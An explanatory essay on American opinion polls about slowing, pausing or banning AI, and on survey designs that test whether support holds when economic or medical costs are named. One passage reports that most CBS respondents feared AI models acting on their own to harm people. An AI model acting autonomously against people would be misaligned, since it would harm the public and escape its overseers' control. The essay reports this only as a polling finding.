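# How naming economic and medical benefits changes support for AI slowdowns

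## Pause and slowdown questions without a stated cost

Opinion polls in the United States regularly find majorities in favour of developing artificial intelligence (AI) more slowly, or of halting some of that work until the technology is safer. Most of these polls do not mention that a slowdown might delay new medicines or prevent some economic growth. A smaller group of questions does mention such losses. Their results matter for judging how well majority support would hold up in a political debate, because a real law restraining AI would have downsides and its opponents would make sure that voters heard about them.

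The debate over such laws was already well under way by the autumn of 2026. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that even leaders of the companies building the most powerful models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage.

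To tell whether naming a cost reduces support, we need to know how many people support a slowdown when no cost is named. That number depends a good deal on which options the pollster offers.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

A slowdown means developing AI more slowly than companies would on their own. A pause stops development, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met, such as scientists agreeing that a system is safe. A ban forbids something permanently. Proposed bans usually cover superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at nearly all mental tasks, but not ordinary AI products.

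These policies also differ in what people would give up. A slowdown might delay a discovery by some months, while a ban on one kind of system permanently gives up any benefits that only that kind could provide. Yet pollsters sometimes combine different policies in one question. In *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), a report by Just Capital, a non-profit that studies public opinion about business, 72% of Americans support "pausing or slowing AI development" to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. Half of that group supports it strongly and half somewhat. The report then describes the same people as supporting "a pause", which overstates their answer. Someone who wanted slightly slower development but strongly opposed a halt could express that only by saying yes.

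### Whether AI is moving too fast

The simplest questions ask about the pace of AI and don't mention policy. Three national polls of adults asked such questions in 2026. Pew Research Center reported one in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the polling company YouGov ran another for *The Economist*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the third, which the Associated Press conducts with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It had 2,140 respondents and a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

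| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, from Labow and Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Differences in the answer options probably explain much of the apparent rise in worry in the spring and its fall by the autumn. Sixteen per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, which is more than in the May poll. YouGov's three answers already add up to 100%, so its results include no unsure respondents.

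A second Economist/YouGov poll, from 29 May to 1 June, shows how much such details can change a result. It asked what YouGov (2026) calls a similar question, and 59% of Independents said that AI was advancing too quickly, down from 69% three weeks earlier. The share fell from 77% to 71% among Democrats and from 68% to 66% among Republicans. In the later poll, 19% of Independents chose "about right" and more than a fifth gave some other answer. Most of that fifth were probably unsure, since hardly anyone in these polls thinks AI is advancing too slowly. Some of the change is surely noise, because the subgroups are small. Still, the Independents' figure fell ten points with no cost mentioned in either poll, which is a reason for caution in everything that follows. When support is five points lower in a poll that names a cost than in another pollster's poll that does not, the cost may not explain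 any of the difference.

In the AP-NORC survey, majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too quickly, but the gap between Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) was 22 points, compared with nine points in YouGov's poll from early May. Trump's public opposition to a slowdown might explain part of the wider gap, as might the change of pollster.

None of this establishes that people want anyone to act. A person can think that AI is moving too fast and also think that the government would handle a slowdown badly, or they may see the speed as a fact of life that people adapt to. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance. At least 42% must have agreed with both. Those answers are compatible, but someone who mainly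 feels that they ought to keep up doesn't obviously support restraint.

### Asking for a policy

Questions about a policy come closer to what a legislator would want to know. The clearest example is Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), based on a survey of 1,509 U.S. adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place, and asked for their view. Sixty-seven per cent were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were not sure, so net support (the share in favour minus the share opposed) was 51 points.

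Strong opinions were also lopsided, with 36% strongly favouring the pause and 5% strongly opposing it. However, Verasight's question credited the idea to experts and mentioned no experts who disagreed. It also described the pause as temporary, with a condition for ending it that most people would find reasonable. This wording favours the pause, but the result is still useful as a rough estimate of how high support can go when nothing in the question counts against it.

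*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports similar results from a survey of 2,000 U.S. adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute works to steer technology away from large-scale risks, so it has a stake in the answer. Sixty-four per cent of respondents wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. On a different question, 64% also wanted to hold back superhuman AI, either for good or until someone has shown that it is safe and that people can control it. This second figure combines people who want a pause with people who want a ban.

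Respondents in that survey had more information than most, because they read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and rated reasons for and against developing them. Only 5% wanted either technology "as quickly as possible". But 73% also supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and since 64% backed an immediate halt, at least 37% of the sample backed both. The two can't happen at once, though a person might want a halt now and careful development afterwards. I suspect many readers will think it more likely that people were approving of caution in whatever form the survey offered it.

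The most demanding proposal that a pollster has tested is also the most recent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that this made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the bill would permanently forbid developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

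Data for Progress, a polling firm, put the proposal to a sample of just over 1,300 likely voters, and the progressive news site Common Dreams reported the results a week after the announcement. Sixty-eight per cent supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was similar across parties, at 72% among Democrats, 70% among independent and third-party voters and 63% among Republicans.

Support is almost identical to Verasight's result from the summer of 2025, but opposition is nine points higher and fewer people are undecided. Perhaps a year of argument led doubters to take a position. But likely voters differ from all adults and tend to have more opinions about bills, so the comparison can't show whether that happened. A more important limit here is that respondents gave one answer on a package containing both a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so a voter who liked the pause but was uneasy about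 the ban counts the same as one who wanted both.

### What happens when people can choose something milder

All of the policy results so far come from asking people to accept or reject a proposal. The results differ when people can choose from a range of options. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, asked respondents which of four statements about what AI companies in the United States should do came closest to their own thinking. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

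By the definitions above, stopping until someone can evaluate safety is a pause. About two thirds of the public support a pause when the only alternative is rejecting it, but under a third choose it when a slowdown is also an option. Some of that difference must come from other features of the polls. Verasight asked about systems that outperform humans at most tasks, while Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which could include many more systems. The polls were also a year apart. Still, it is hard to see how these features could explain a 37-point gap, so many people who say yes to a pause would probably accept a slowdown instead, or even prefer one.

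The CBS News poll *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, similarly reported as its headline finding that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it". Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so people who fear the technology evidently do not automatically want to halt it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, more than twice the share who wanted to stop.

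Fewer people support a ban than a pause. When the Future of Life Institute asked about expert-level AI, meaning systems that match human experts, 17% said it should never be allowed and 40% said it should be halted until proven safe. The combined 57% is somewhat below the 64% who would hold back superhuman AI, and less than a third of that 57% wanted a ban. The institute did not report the same split for superhuman AI, where one would expect more support for a ban.

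Measures milder than a slowdown get more support than any of these. Ninety-one per cent of the Quinnipiac University Poll's respondents thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on polling in June, voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative the survey set against them. Within the Quinnipiac poll, support is 91% for guardrails, 77% for slowing or stopping, and 30% for stopping, so a claim that "the public wants to restrain AI" could refer to any of those figures.

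Baseline support for a slowdown, with no cost stated, is somewhere in the seventies, going by Quinnipiac's combined 77% and Just Capital's 72%. Baseline support for a pause is in the mid to high sixties if people can only accept or reject one, and about 30% if they can pick a slowdown instead. Comparing a pause question that names a cost with a slowdown question that names none would therefore confuse the effect of the cost with the effect of asking about a pause instead of a slowdown.

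### The missing price

The public values things that a slowdown might put at risk. CBS found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI. In the AP-NORC poll, most adults said that growing the U.S. economy was a highly important aim for the government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half said the same about promoting technological innovation. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey ranked solving major social and scientific challenges among the best reasons to develop advanced AI.

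But the polls asked about these hopes and about support for restraint in separate questions. Verasight told people when a pause would end but not what it might delay. Quinnipiac framed the choice between stopping and slowing around safety. Voters were asked whether they supported or opposed the Sanders-Casar proposal, and even though it includes a permanent ban, the published account of the question mentions no forgone cure, job or pay rise. Someone who favored restraint in every question might have weighed those losses and accepted them, or might never have thought of them.

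## Three views of how firm the majority is

People who study or campaign on AI policy disagree about whether majority support for a slowdown would hold if voters had the lost economic and medical benefits in mind. Some think the public has already considered the downsides and still prefers caution. Others expect support to fall once opponents make their case. Several survey researchers doubt that most people's opinions are settled enough to predict how they would respond.

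### The majority is firm

The AI Policy Institute argues most directly that voters have considered the other side. Its June 2026 report says pollsters had rarely measured views on AI regulation against the trade-offs, so the institute made voters choose between pairs of policies. It says it set most options against their strongest objection, and stresses that mandatory standards still won. Support for federal oversight also stayed above half in all eight wordings the institute tried. In the web version of the report, it concludes that the majority "runs deeper than one number".

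Daniel Colson, executive director of the AI Policy Institute, has offered a reason why people might support a slowdown even if it delays AI's benefits. In the institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, which reports a March 2024 poll, he compares AI to nuclear technology and says that people who ignore its catastrophic risks won't be able to use its power for good. Someone who agrees could still support a slowdown after hearing that it would delay a cure, because they expect careful development to produce more cures in the end. The same poll found that voters who saw AI as uniquely powerful were more likely to want a slow, controlled approach than those who saw it as one more technology. Telling people how much AI can do might therefore increase support for restraint.

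The Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument from its own survey. It says Americans recognise AI's general promise, and it calls their preference for strong oversight "a clear mandate" for caution. Respondents who knew more about AI tended to see both its upsides and its downsides, and they wanted tighter safeguards. This suggests that support for caution does not depend on people being unaware of AI's benefits.

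The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides better evidence. It describes a University of Maryland survey in which people read arguments for and against several proposals. Experts from both sides checked the materials. Most respondents found convincing the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, but most still favoured the regulations. Steven Kull, who directs the programme, said the public is wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

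Congress has not acted, even though the public seems sure. The Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) argues that majorities often form years before politicians start writing bills, and gives marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as examples. The United States still has neither congressional term limits nor universal health insurance, so a majority can evidently last a long time without producing a law. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* gives more reason to expect political pressure. It reports, from a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, that people are willing to vote against candidates because of their positions on AI.

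The main weakness of this case is that most of the evidence concerns regulation, and a pause would mean giving up more. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters mandatory standards as an alternative, only about a fifth chose to bar more powerful systems until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the same temporary ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but the institute reads that result as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The institute exists partly to persuade lawmakers to act, so it has a reason to present the majority as solid.

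### The majority is soft

People who expect support to fall often argue from what voters can easily imagine. *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*, a 2023 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes Jim Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He says it has always been easier to imagine machines automating existing jobs than to imagine the new jobs they might create. The article concludes that blocking AI would block the new jobs and the growth that comes with them. If Pethokoukis is right, a poll question that mentions neither dangers nor benefits isn't neutral, because respondents will think of the dangers on their own.

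Others blame campaigners for the public's fear of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attributed public distrust to "propaganda money" from a small circle of wealthy donors. His evidence included polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap is little evidence of the donors' influence, because two countries with such different media and politics could differ for many reasons. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement Sacks was criticising, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, while the donors talk about extinction. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, complains more narrowly that some organisations survey the public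 to find messages that will turn people against AI. Opponents of a slowdown could use the same method to regain public support for AI.

Leading the Future, a fund that backs AI-friendly candidates, and its affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, planned to spend $140 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). The group believes that wider use of AI helps to counter the "AI-doomer" sentiment in many surveys, and its own poll found that 52% of Americans expect AI to have a positive impact. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported in August that Build American AI was starting a campaign to support data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. TechNet, a technology industry group, has also paid for advertisements about AI's benefits (*AI for America is a $25 million initiative*).

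The claim that the public has heard only one side is therefore harder to defend now than it was in 2023. The AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls found their majorities in September 2026, when this spending was well under way. But much of the money backs particular candidates, and an advertisement for a data centre doesn't describe what people would lose under a pause.

Support may also fall because few voters treat AI as a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a mid-2026 poll in which 27% of registered voters thought that AI would probably cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A politician could reasonably conclude that opposing a slowdown would lose few votes. This is hard to reconcile with the Institute for Family Studies' finding, though people who tell a pollster they would vote against someone over AI may still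 vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

Some people who take AI's dangers seriously also think a pause is a weak political demand. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compares campaigners for a pause with people who oppose new housing. Opponents of housing usually ask for homes that are affordable and don't destroy habitats, rather than saying they are against houses. If no developer can meet the conditions, nothing gets built. Clare suggests that AI campaigners should ask companies to prove their systems are safe. That might slow AI down about as much as a pause would, but it gives opponents of a slowdown a less obvious loss to complain about. If he is right, support could be firm for strict conditions and soft for a pause, even when the practical effects are similar.

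Leicht wrote *Press Play To Continue* in 2026, after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. He calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics" and doesn't expect it to stay popular. Its supporters include people who worry about jobs, the environment, the power of technology companies or human extinction, and he expects these groups to disagree once someone has to write the details. He also expects moderates to condemn a pause because doing so is an easy way to show that they aren't against growth. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours. Most of these points concern Congress, where a proposal can fail and still be popular with the public. But voters often adopt the views of politicians they trust, so opposition in Congress could eventually reduce public support.

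### It is too early to tell

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about an AI pause, a few weeks after prominent researchers and executives called for one in an open letter. It found about twice as much support as opposition and thought this result was robust to moderate changes in wording. But it warned that the topic was complicated and probably new to most respondents, and that researchers still had to make sure their questions elicited "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

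A pseudo-opinion is an answer that someone makes up on the spot because a pollster has asked. The person had no view before the question and may not have one afterwards, though they aren't lying. Most of Rethink Priorities' respondents said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and the organisation expected that events and media coverage could still change opinion substantially.

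People may also be answering different questions. In *What Do People Really Think About AI*, Second Raven asked 500 U.S. adults in October 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Of those who had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62% said the benefits were greater, compared with 31% of those who had also considered effects on society, such as job losses or privacy.

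This makes trade-off questions harder to interpret. If support for a pause falls when a question mentions cures, respondents may have weighed the cures against the danger, or the mention of medicine may have made them picture a tool for reading scans instead of a superintelligence. The percentages could be the same either way, but only in the first case would they measure how much respondents would give up for safety.

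Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Rob Wiblin in an interview that films have primed many people who know little about how AI works, and that a notable share of open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

Unsettled opinion won't necessarily move against restraint. Second Raven expects views of AI to get worse as more people consider its effects on society. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, says the public is waiting to see what politicians will do, and either party could benefit by convincing people that its approach is right.

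Rethink Priorities' warning is now more than three years old, and AI is much more familiar. In an early 2026 survey by Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, nearly two thirds of Americans said they used AI at least weekly, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). But using a chatbot every week teaches people very little about what a pause would involve. Steady poll results don't rule out pseudo-opinions either, because the totals will barely move if many people change their answers from month to month but about as many switch in each direction.

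### Where the views disagree

Each view could be right about a different policy. Public support might be firm for safety standards and soft for a pause, while the public might be undecided about a permanent ban on superintelligence. But for any one policy, the views differ on five points that polls could help settle.

One open question is whether people who accept a vaguely described loss would also accept a concrete one. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that voters generally support rules favouring safety and data security, even if those rules slow development. But slower development could mean a slightly worse chatbot next year or a treatment that arrives too late for a relative. In the Fathom survey, support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when cooperation would require the United States to cede control,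 yet according to the study, the public's top priorities held up when the trade-offs were spelled out. The best test would randomly assign people in one sample to read about different losses from the same policy. Similar support across the groups would be evidence that the majority is firm, while a steady fall as the losses became more specific would be evidence that it is soft. If two descriptions of the same loss produced very different answers, people probably wouldn't have a settled view.

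Willingness to give up AI's benefits is also weak evidence of firm support for a slowdown if people doubt those benefits will arrive. In a December 2023 release from the AI Policy Institute, Colson said that the public "isn't convinced by what the tech companies have been selling". Such doubt would help explain the high support for restraint, but that support could then fall if AI visibly delivered a major benefit. The Future of Life Institute's finding about knowledgeable respondents suggests that people who expect large benefits might still want a slowdown. However, Rethink Priorities found that people who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, which favours the view that support is soft. If people's expectations of AI changed with each description of it, a single poll couldn't settle how firm support is.

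Medical benefits may matter more to people than economic ones. When Narrative Strategies asked registered voters in June 2026 which benefits of AI would matter most to them personally, 33% chose better medical or scientific research and 12% chose new jobs, industries and economic growth. If support for a slowdown held up when a question mentioned lost growth but not when it mentioned delayed treatments, asking only about economic costs would make the majority look firmer than it is, because a competent opponent would talk about the treatments. If neither cost changed support, that would usually point to a firm majority, but pollsters should check that respondents had noticed the cost, since otherwise we would learn nothing about how they weigh it.

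It's also unclear how support is affected by enforcement doubt, the belief that a halt would not be adopted, obeyed or checked. Around half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", while 64% wanted an immediate pause, so roughly one in seven or more wanted a pause while expecting the opposite. For them, doubt seems to have lowered expectations without removing support. But Leicht's argument suggests that doubt could reduce support too. He thinks a pause depends on an enforceable international treaty, since any country that refused to join could become the new centre of AI development. A voter who accepted this might decide that a pause would sacrifice the benefits without bringing safety. Comparing doubters with everyone else wouldn't settle the question, because people who already dislike a pause have a reason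 to say it wouldn't work. A better test would raise the doubt with a random half of the sample. Support would look firm if it was the same in both halves, and soft if it was lower among those who heard the doubt. If people gave inconsistent answers about whether a halt could work, they probably hadn't thought about enforcement yet.

Finally, the views differ on whether answers last once people have heard both sides. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% of voters preferred a single national AI policy to separate state policies, and 75% did after a long series of questions that mostly argued for it. Those arguments reinforced what most respondents already thought, so the poll can't show whether opposing arguments would shrink a majority. The Program for Public Consultation included the case against regulation, which is a harder test. But it measured support at the end of the survey,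 while a political campaign lasts for months and party leaders take sides. If support for a slowdown withstood strong opposing arguments and lasted for weeks afterward, that support would be hard to call soft. A lasting fall would mean that opponents had been right about the effect of their arguments. If people mostly agreed with whichever side they had heard last, then returned to their original answers, Rethink Priorities' warning would still apply.

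## Ways a poll question can state a cost

To find out whether people would still support a slowdown with its costs in mind, a pollster has to mention a cost. There are several ways to do that, and each can make support look firmer or softer than it is. To compare them, suppose a poll starts from the plain question "Do you support or oppose a pause on more powerful AI?" and the cost is a delay to new medicines. All sample wordings about this pause are invented.

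### Adding the cost to the question

An "even if" question states the cost in a short clause, such as "Do you support or oppose a pause on more powerful AI, even if new medicines arrive later?" Gallup has asked about AI safety rules this way, with slower development as the cost. Pollsters can also raise a doubt instead of a cost. In the 1980s, they asked Americans about a nuclear weapons freeze and mentioned that the other side might cheat.

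A short clause stating a cost can change a poll's result a great deal. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq. Sixty-eight per cent of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", only 43% did.

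Respondents can easily imagine thousands of casualties, but "new medicines arrive later" could mean a delay of a few weeks or ten years, and the medicines could be for a disease they have never heard of. People who imagine a trivial delay will readily accept it, and the pollster may then report that the public supports a pause even at the expense of medical progress. High support on a vague "even if" question shows only that people accept the cost they imagined.

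Some "even if" questions also ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. This introduces agreement bias, the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the question. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports that it can distort estimates of how many people hold a belief. According to Pew Research Center, the bias is stronger among people with less education and information. Some people who agree that "we should pause AI even if it delays new medicines" would therefore also agree that "we should not delay new medicines by pausing AI".

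One remedy is to ask people about both support and opposition. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey in which people rated their agreement with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with a second statement that began "I oppose" instead. The researchers reversed the scores for the second statement before averaging, so someone who agreed with both scored near the middle of the scale.

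### Making people choose

A forced choice avoids agreement bias by offering two statements: "Which comes closer to your view? We should pause more powerful AI until scientists can show it is safe, or we should keep developing it so that new medicines arrive sooner." Respondents can pick only one, so their answers show whether they put safety or faster medicines first when the two conflict.

Questions that ask people to choose between two statements don't show how many people like the winning policy. Someone might choose the pause because the other statement sounds reckless, and still oppose a pause if asked about it alone. The AI Policy Institute gave a similar explanation for the large majority that preferred the temporary ban in its poll to no regulation.

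The outcome also depends on how specific each statement is. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When the alternative to domestic policy was "the war on terrorism", 52% chose the war on terrorism and 33% chose domestic policy. A pollster could probably shift results similarly by replacing "economic growth" with "a treatment for Alzheimer's disease", or "safety" with "preventing human extinction". Pairing a vivid statement with an abstract one makes a question lopsided, even when both statements are true.

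A choice between two statements also gives people who want something in between no way to say so. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes an October 2023 survey that let experts and American voters choose among pausing, slowing, maintaining and accelerating AI development. The question didn't include a cost, but a pollster could add one to each option.

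A balanced question gives both sides' arguments and then asks about the policy: "Supporters say a pause would give scientists time to make AI safe. Opponents say it would delay new medicines. Do you support or oppose a pause?" Verasight asked a balanced question about AI in 2024. This format is closer to what voters would hear in a campaign, but a pollster can still give one side a strong argument and the other a weak one. The order of the arguments may also affect answers, so a careful pollster reverses it for half the sample.

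Balanced questions also make it hard to isolate the effect of a cost. Suppose 67% support a pause when they hear no arguments, and 62% support it after hearing both a cost and a safety argument. The cost might have lowered support by five points, or it might have lowered support by 15 while the safety argument raised it by ten.

### Asking the same people again

In a re-ask design, people first answer the plain question. The pollster then gives them new information, such as "Some scientists expect a pause to delay new medicines by two years", and asks again whether they support the pause. This shows who changes their mind. If support falls from 65% to 60%, we can tell whether 5% of people stopped supporting the pause, or 15% stopped and another 10% started.

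*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes two surveys from Harvard University, in which an audience answered the same four questions about AI before and after a public conversation. The speaker argued that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the host raised counterarguments and alternative views. The second survey also asked how much people had previously heard about the arguments, which helps to separate those who were new to the subject from those who had already made up their minds.

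A re-ask design makes it hard to tell how much of a change in support comes from the arguments. Someone who has just told an interviewer that they support a pause may want to look consistent, which can hide a real loss of support. But some respondents may guess that the pollster mentioned medicines to change their answer, and go along with it. One way to check is to have a separate group answer twice without hearing anything in between.

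When a poll asks about several costs in a row, an earlier question may also change the answers to a later one (an order effect). In October 2003, Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans favoured letting same-sex couples enter legal agreements with the same rights as marriage, but 45% did when the question came straight after one about same-sex marriage. A slowdown might similarly look more moderate to people who had just been asked about banning AI permanently.

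### Giving random groups different wordings

In a split-sample experiment, nobody sees both versions of a question, so respondents feel no pressure to answer them consistently. One random half of the sample might get the plain question about a pause, and the other half the "even if" version. Random assignment should make the halves alike in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

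Take an invented example with 500 people in each half. Support for a pause is 65% without a cost and 55% with one, a difference of 10 points. To find the margin of error on that difference, multiply the share in favour by the share not in favour in each half, divide by the number of people, add the two results, take the square root and multiply by 1.96:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 500) ≈ 0.06

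The measured loss of support, 10 points, has a 95% margin of error of about six points. If the pollster repeated the experiment many times, the result would be within six points of the true difference about 95% of the time. The true loss is therefore probably between 4 and 16 points.

In practice the margin is usually wider. Some groups are less likely to answer polls, so pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population. This weighting makes the results less precise, and the design effect measures the loss by comparing the poll with a simple random sample of the same size. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from June and July with a design effect of 1.67, so its 1,320 respondents provided about as much precision as a simple random sample of 790 people. The margin is multiplied by the square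 root of the design effect, here about 1.3, so the six points in the invented example become about eight.

The true loss could then be anywhere from two to 18 points. A loss of two points would hardly matter politically, while 18 would be more than a quarter of the pause's supporters. If the measured difference had been five points, the sample would have been too small to tell whether mentioning the cost had any effect, so the result would not have shown that support was firm.

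Naming economic benefits can have a small effect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs. These participants were 2.6 percentage points less likely to want politicians to intervene than those who read no statement. An experiment with two groups of 500 people would probably have missed an effect that small.

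Random assignment can't fix a bad question. If the "even if" clause is vague, the experiment precisely measures the effect of a vague clause.

This arithmetic works only if the 65% and the 55% come from the same poll. The margin of error accounts only for chance differences in who ended up in each half of the sample, and separate polls can also differ in wording, answer options, sampling and date.

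Between the Annenberg survey's February–March and June–July waves, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, even though the question and most of the respondents were the same. If the pollsters had added a cost to the second survey, someone comparing the two might have attributed the whole increase to the cost.

### Putting a number on the cost

"Even if" questions can show that people accept some delay, but not how much. Choice experiments can measure this by showing people pairs of plans and asking which they prefer: "Plan A pauses AI for a year, and new cancer drugs arrive six months later. Plan B has no pause and no delay." Researchers vary the length of the pause, the delay and perhaps a price from one pair to the next. They then use many such choices to work out how much of one thing people would give up for another.

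Forrest, Lagarde and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Preferences for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit* to study how quickly regulators should approve cancer drugs. They analysed answers from 870 Americans who had had cancer or had a friend or relative with it. Respondents chose between hypothetical drugs that differed in the strength of the evidence that they would extend life, and in whether they would be available immediately or after six months, one year or two years. On average, respondents would wait up to about 22 months (95% interval 18 to 26) for a drug backed by strong evidence instead of none.

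The questionnaire also repeated an earlier pair exactly and included a pair in which one drug was plainly better. These help show whether people are paying attention, which is a concern in such a repetitive task. Sensitivity to waiting varied widely around the average. It was higher among people over 55, people with low incomes, and respondents whose scenario gave them the least time to live. A similar experiment on AI might find that the average person would accept a year's delay in new treatments but the people most likely to need them would not.

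Choice experiments are less informative when they name a tradeoff without giving its size. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage over those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%. But the proposals didn't specify how much innovation would be lost, so the result doesn't show how much people would give up for safety. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, used more concrete stakes in an experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada, which set lower prices against job losses.

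Readers can also mistake the average from a choice experiment for a majority. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the usual average can favor the opposite of what most people want, because a minority with strong feelings can outweigh a majority with mild ones.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer safety to innovation but care more about whether the government or companies do the regulating. The other 40 care only about innovation. Given a choice between a safety plan and an innovation plan, those 40 always choose innovation. The 60 choose safety if both plans have the same regulator. If the regulators differ, they choose the plan with the regulator they prefer, which is the safety plan half the time. If half of the pairs have matching regulators, people choose the safety plan 45% of the time, even though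 60% of them prefer safety.

None of these designs makes respondents bear the cost they say they would accept. Someone who tells a pollster that they would wait two years for a drug doesn't have to wait, so their answer may not match what they would do in practice. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation, but about 3% signed one.

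### A majority that did not survive its costs

Naming a cost can make a popular policy unpopular. A clear example comes from polling on "Medicare for All", a proposal to replace the United States' mixture of private and public health insurance with a single government plan. *KFF Health Tracking Poll* (Kirzinger, Muñana and Brodie, 2019) reports a telephone survey of 1,190 American adults by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The survey ran from 9 to 14 January 2019 and had a margin of error of three points. Before hearing any arguments, 56% favoured the plan and 42% opposed it.

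KFF then asked, for each of six effects, whether people would favour or oppose the plan "if you heard that it would" have that effect. The full results are in KFF's *Public Opinion on Single-Payer, National Health Plans, and Expanding Access to Medicare*.

| Effect named in the question | Favour | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 42% | +14 |
| Guarantee health insurance as a right | 71% | 27% | +45 |
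| End premiums and reduce out-of-pocket costs | 67% | 30% | +37 |
| Eliminate private health insurance companies | 37% | 58% | −21 |
| Require most Americans to pay more in taxes | 37% | 60% | −23 |
| Threaten the current Medicare programme | 32% | 60% | −28 |
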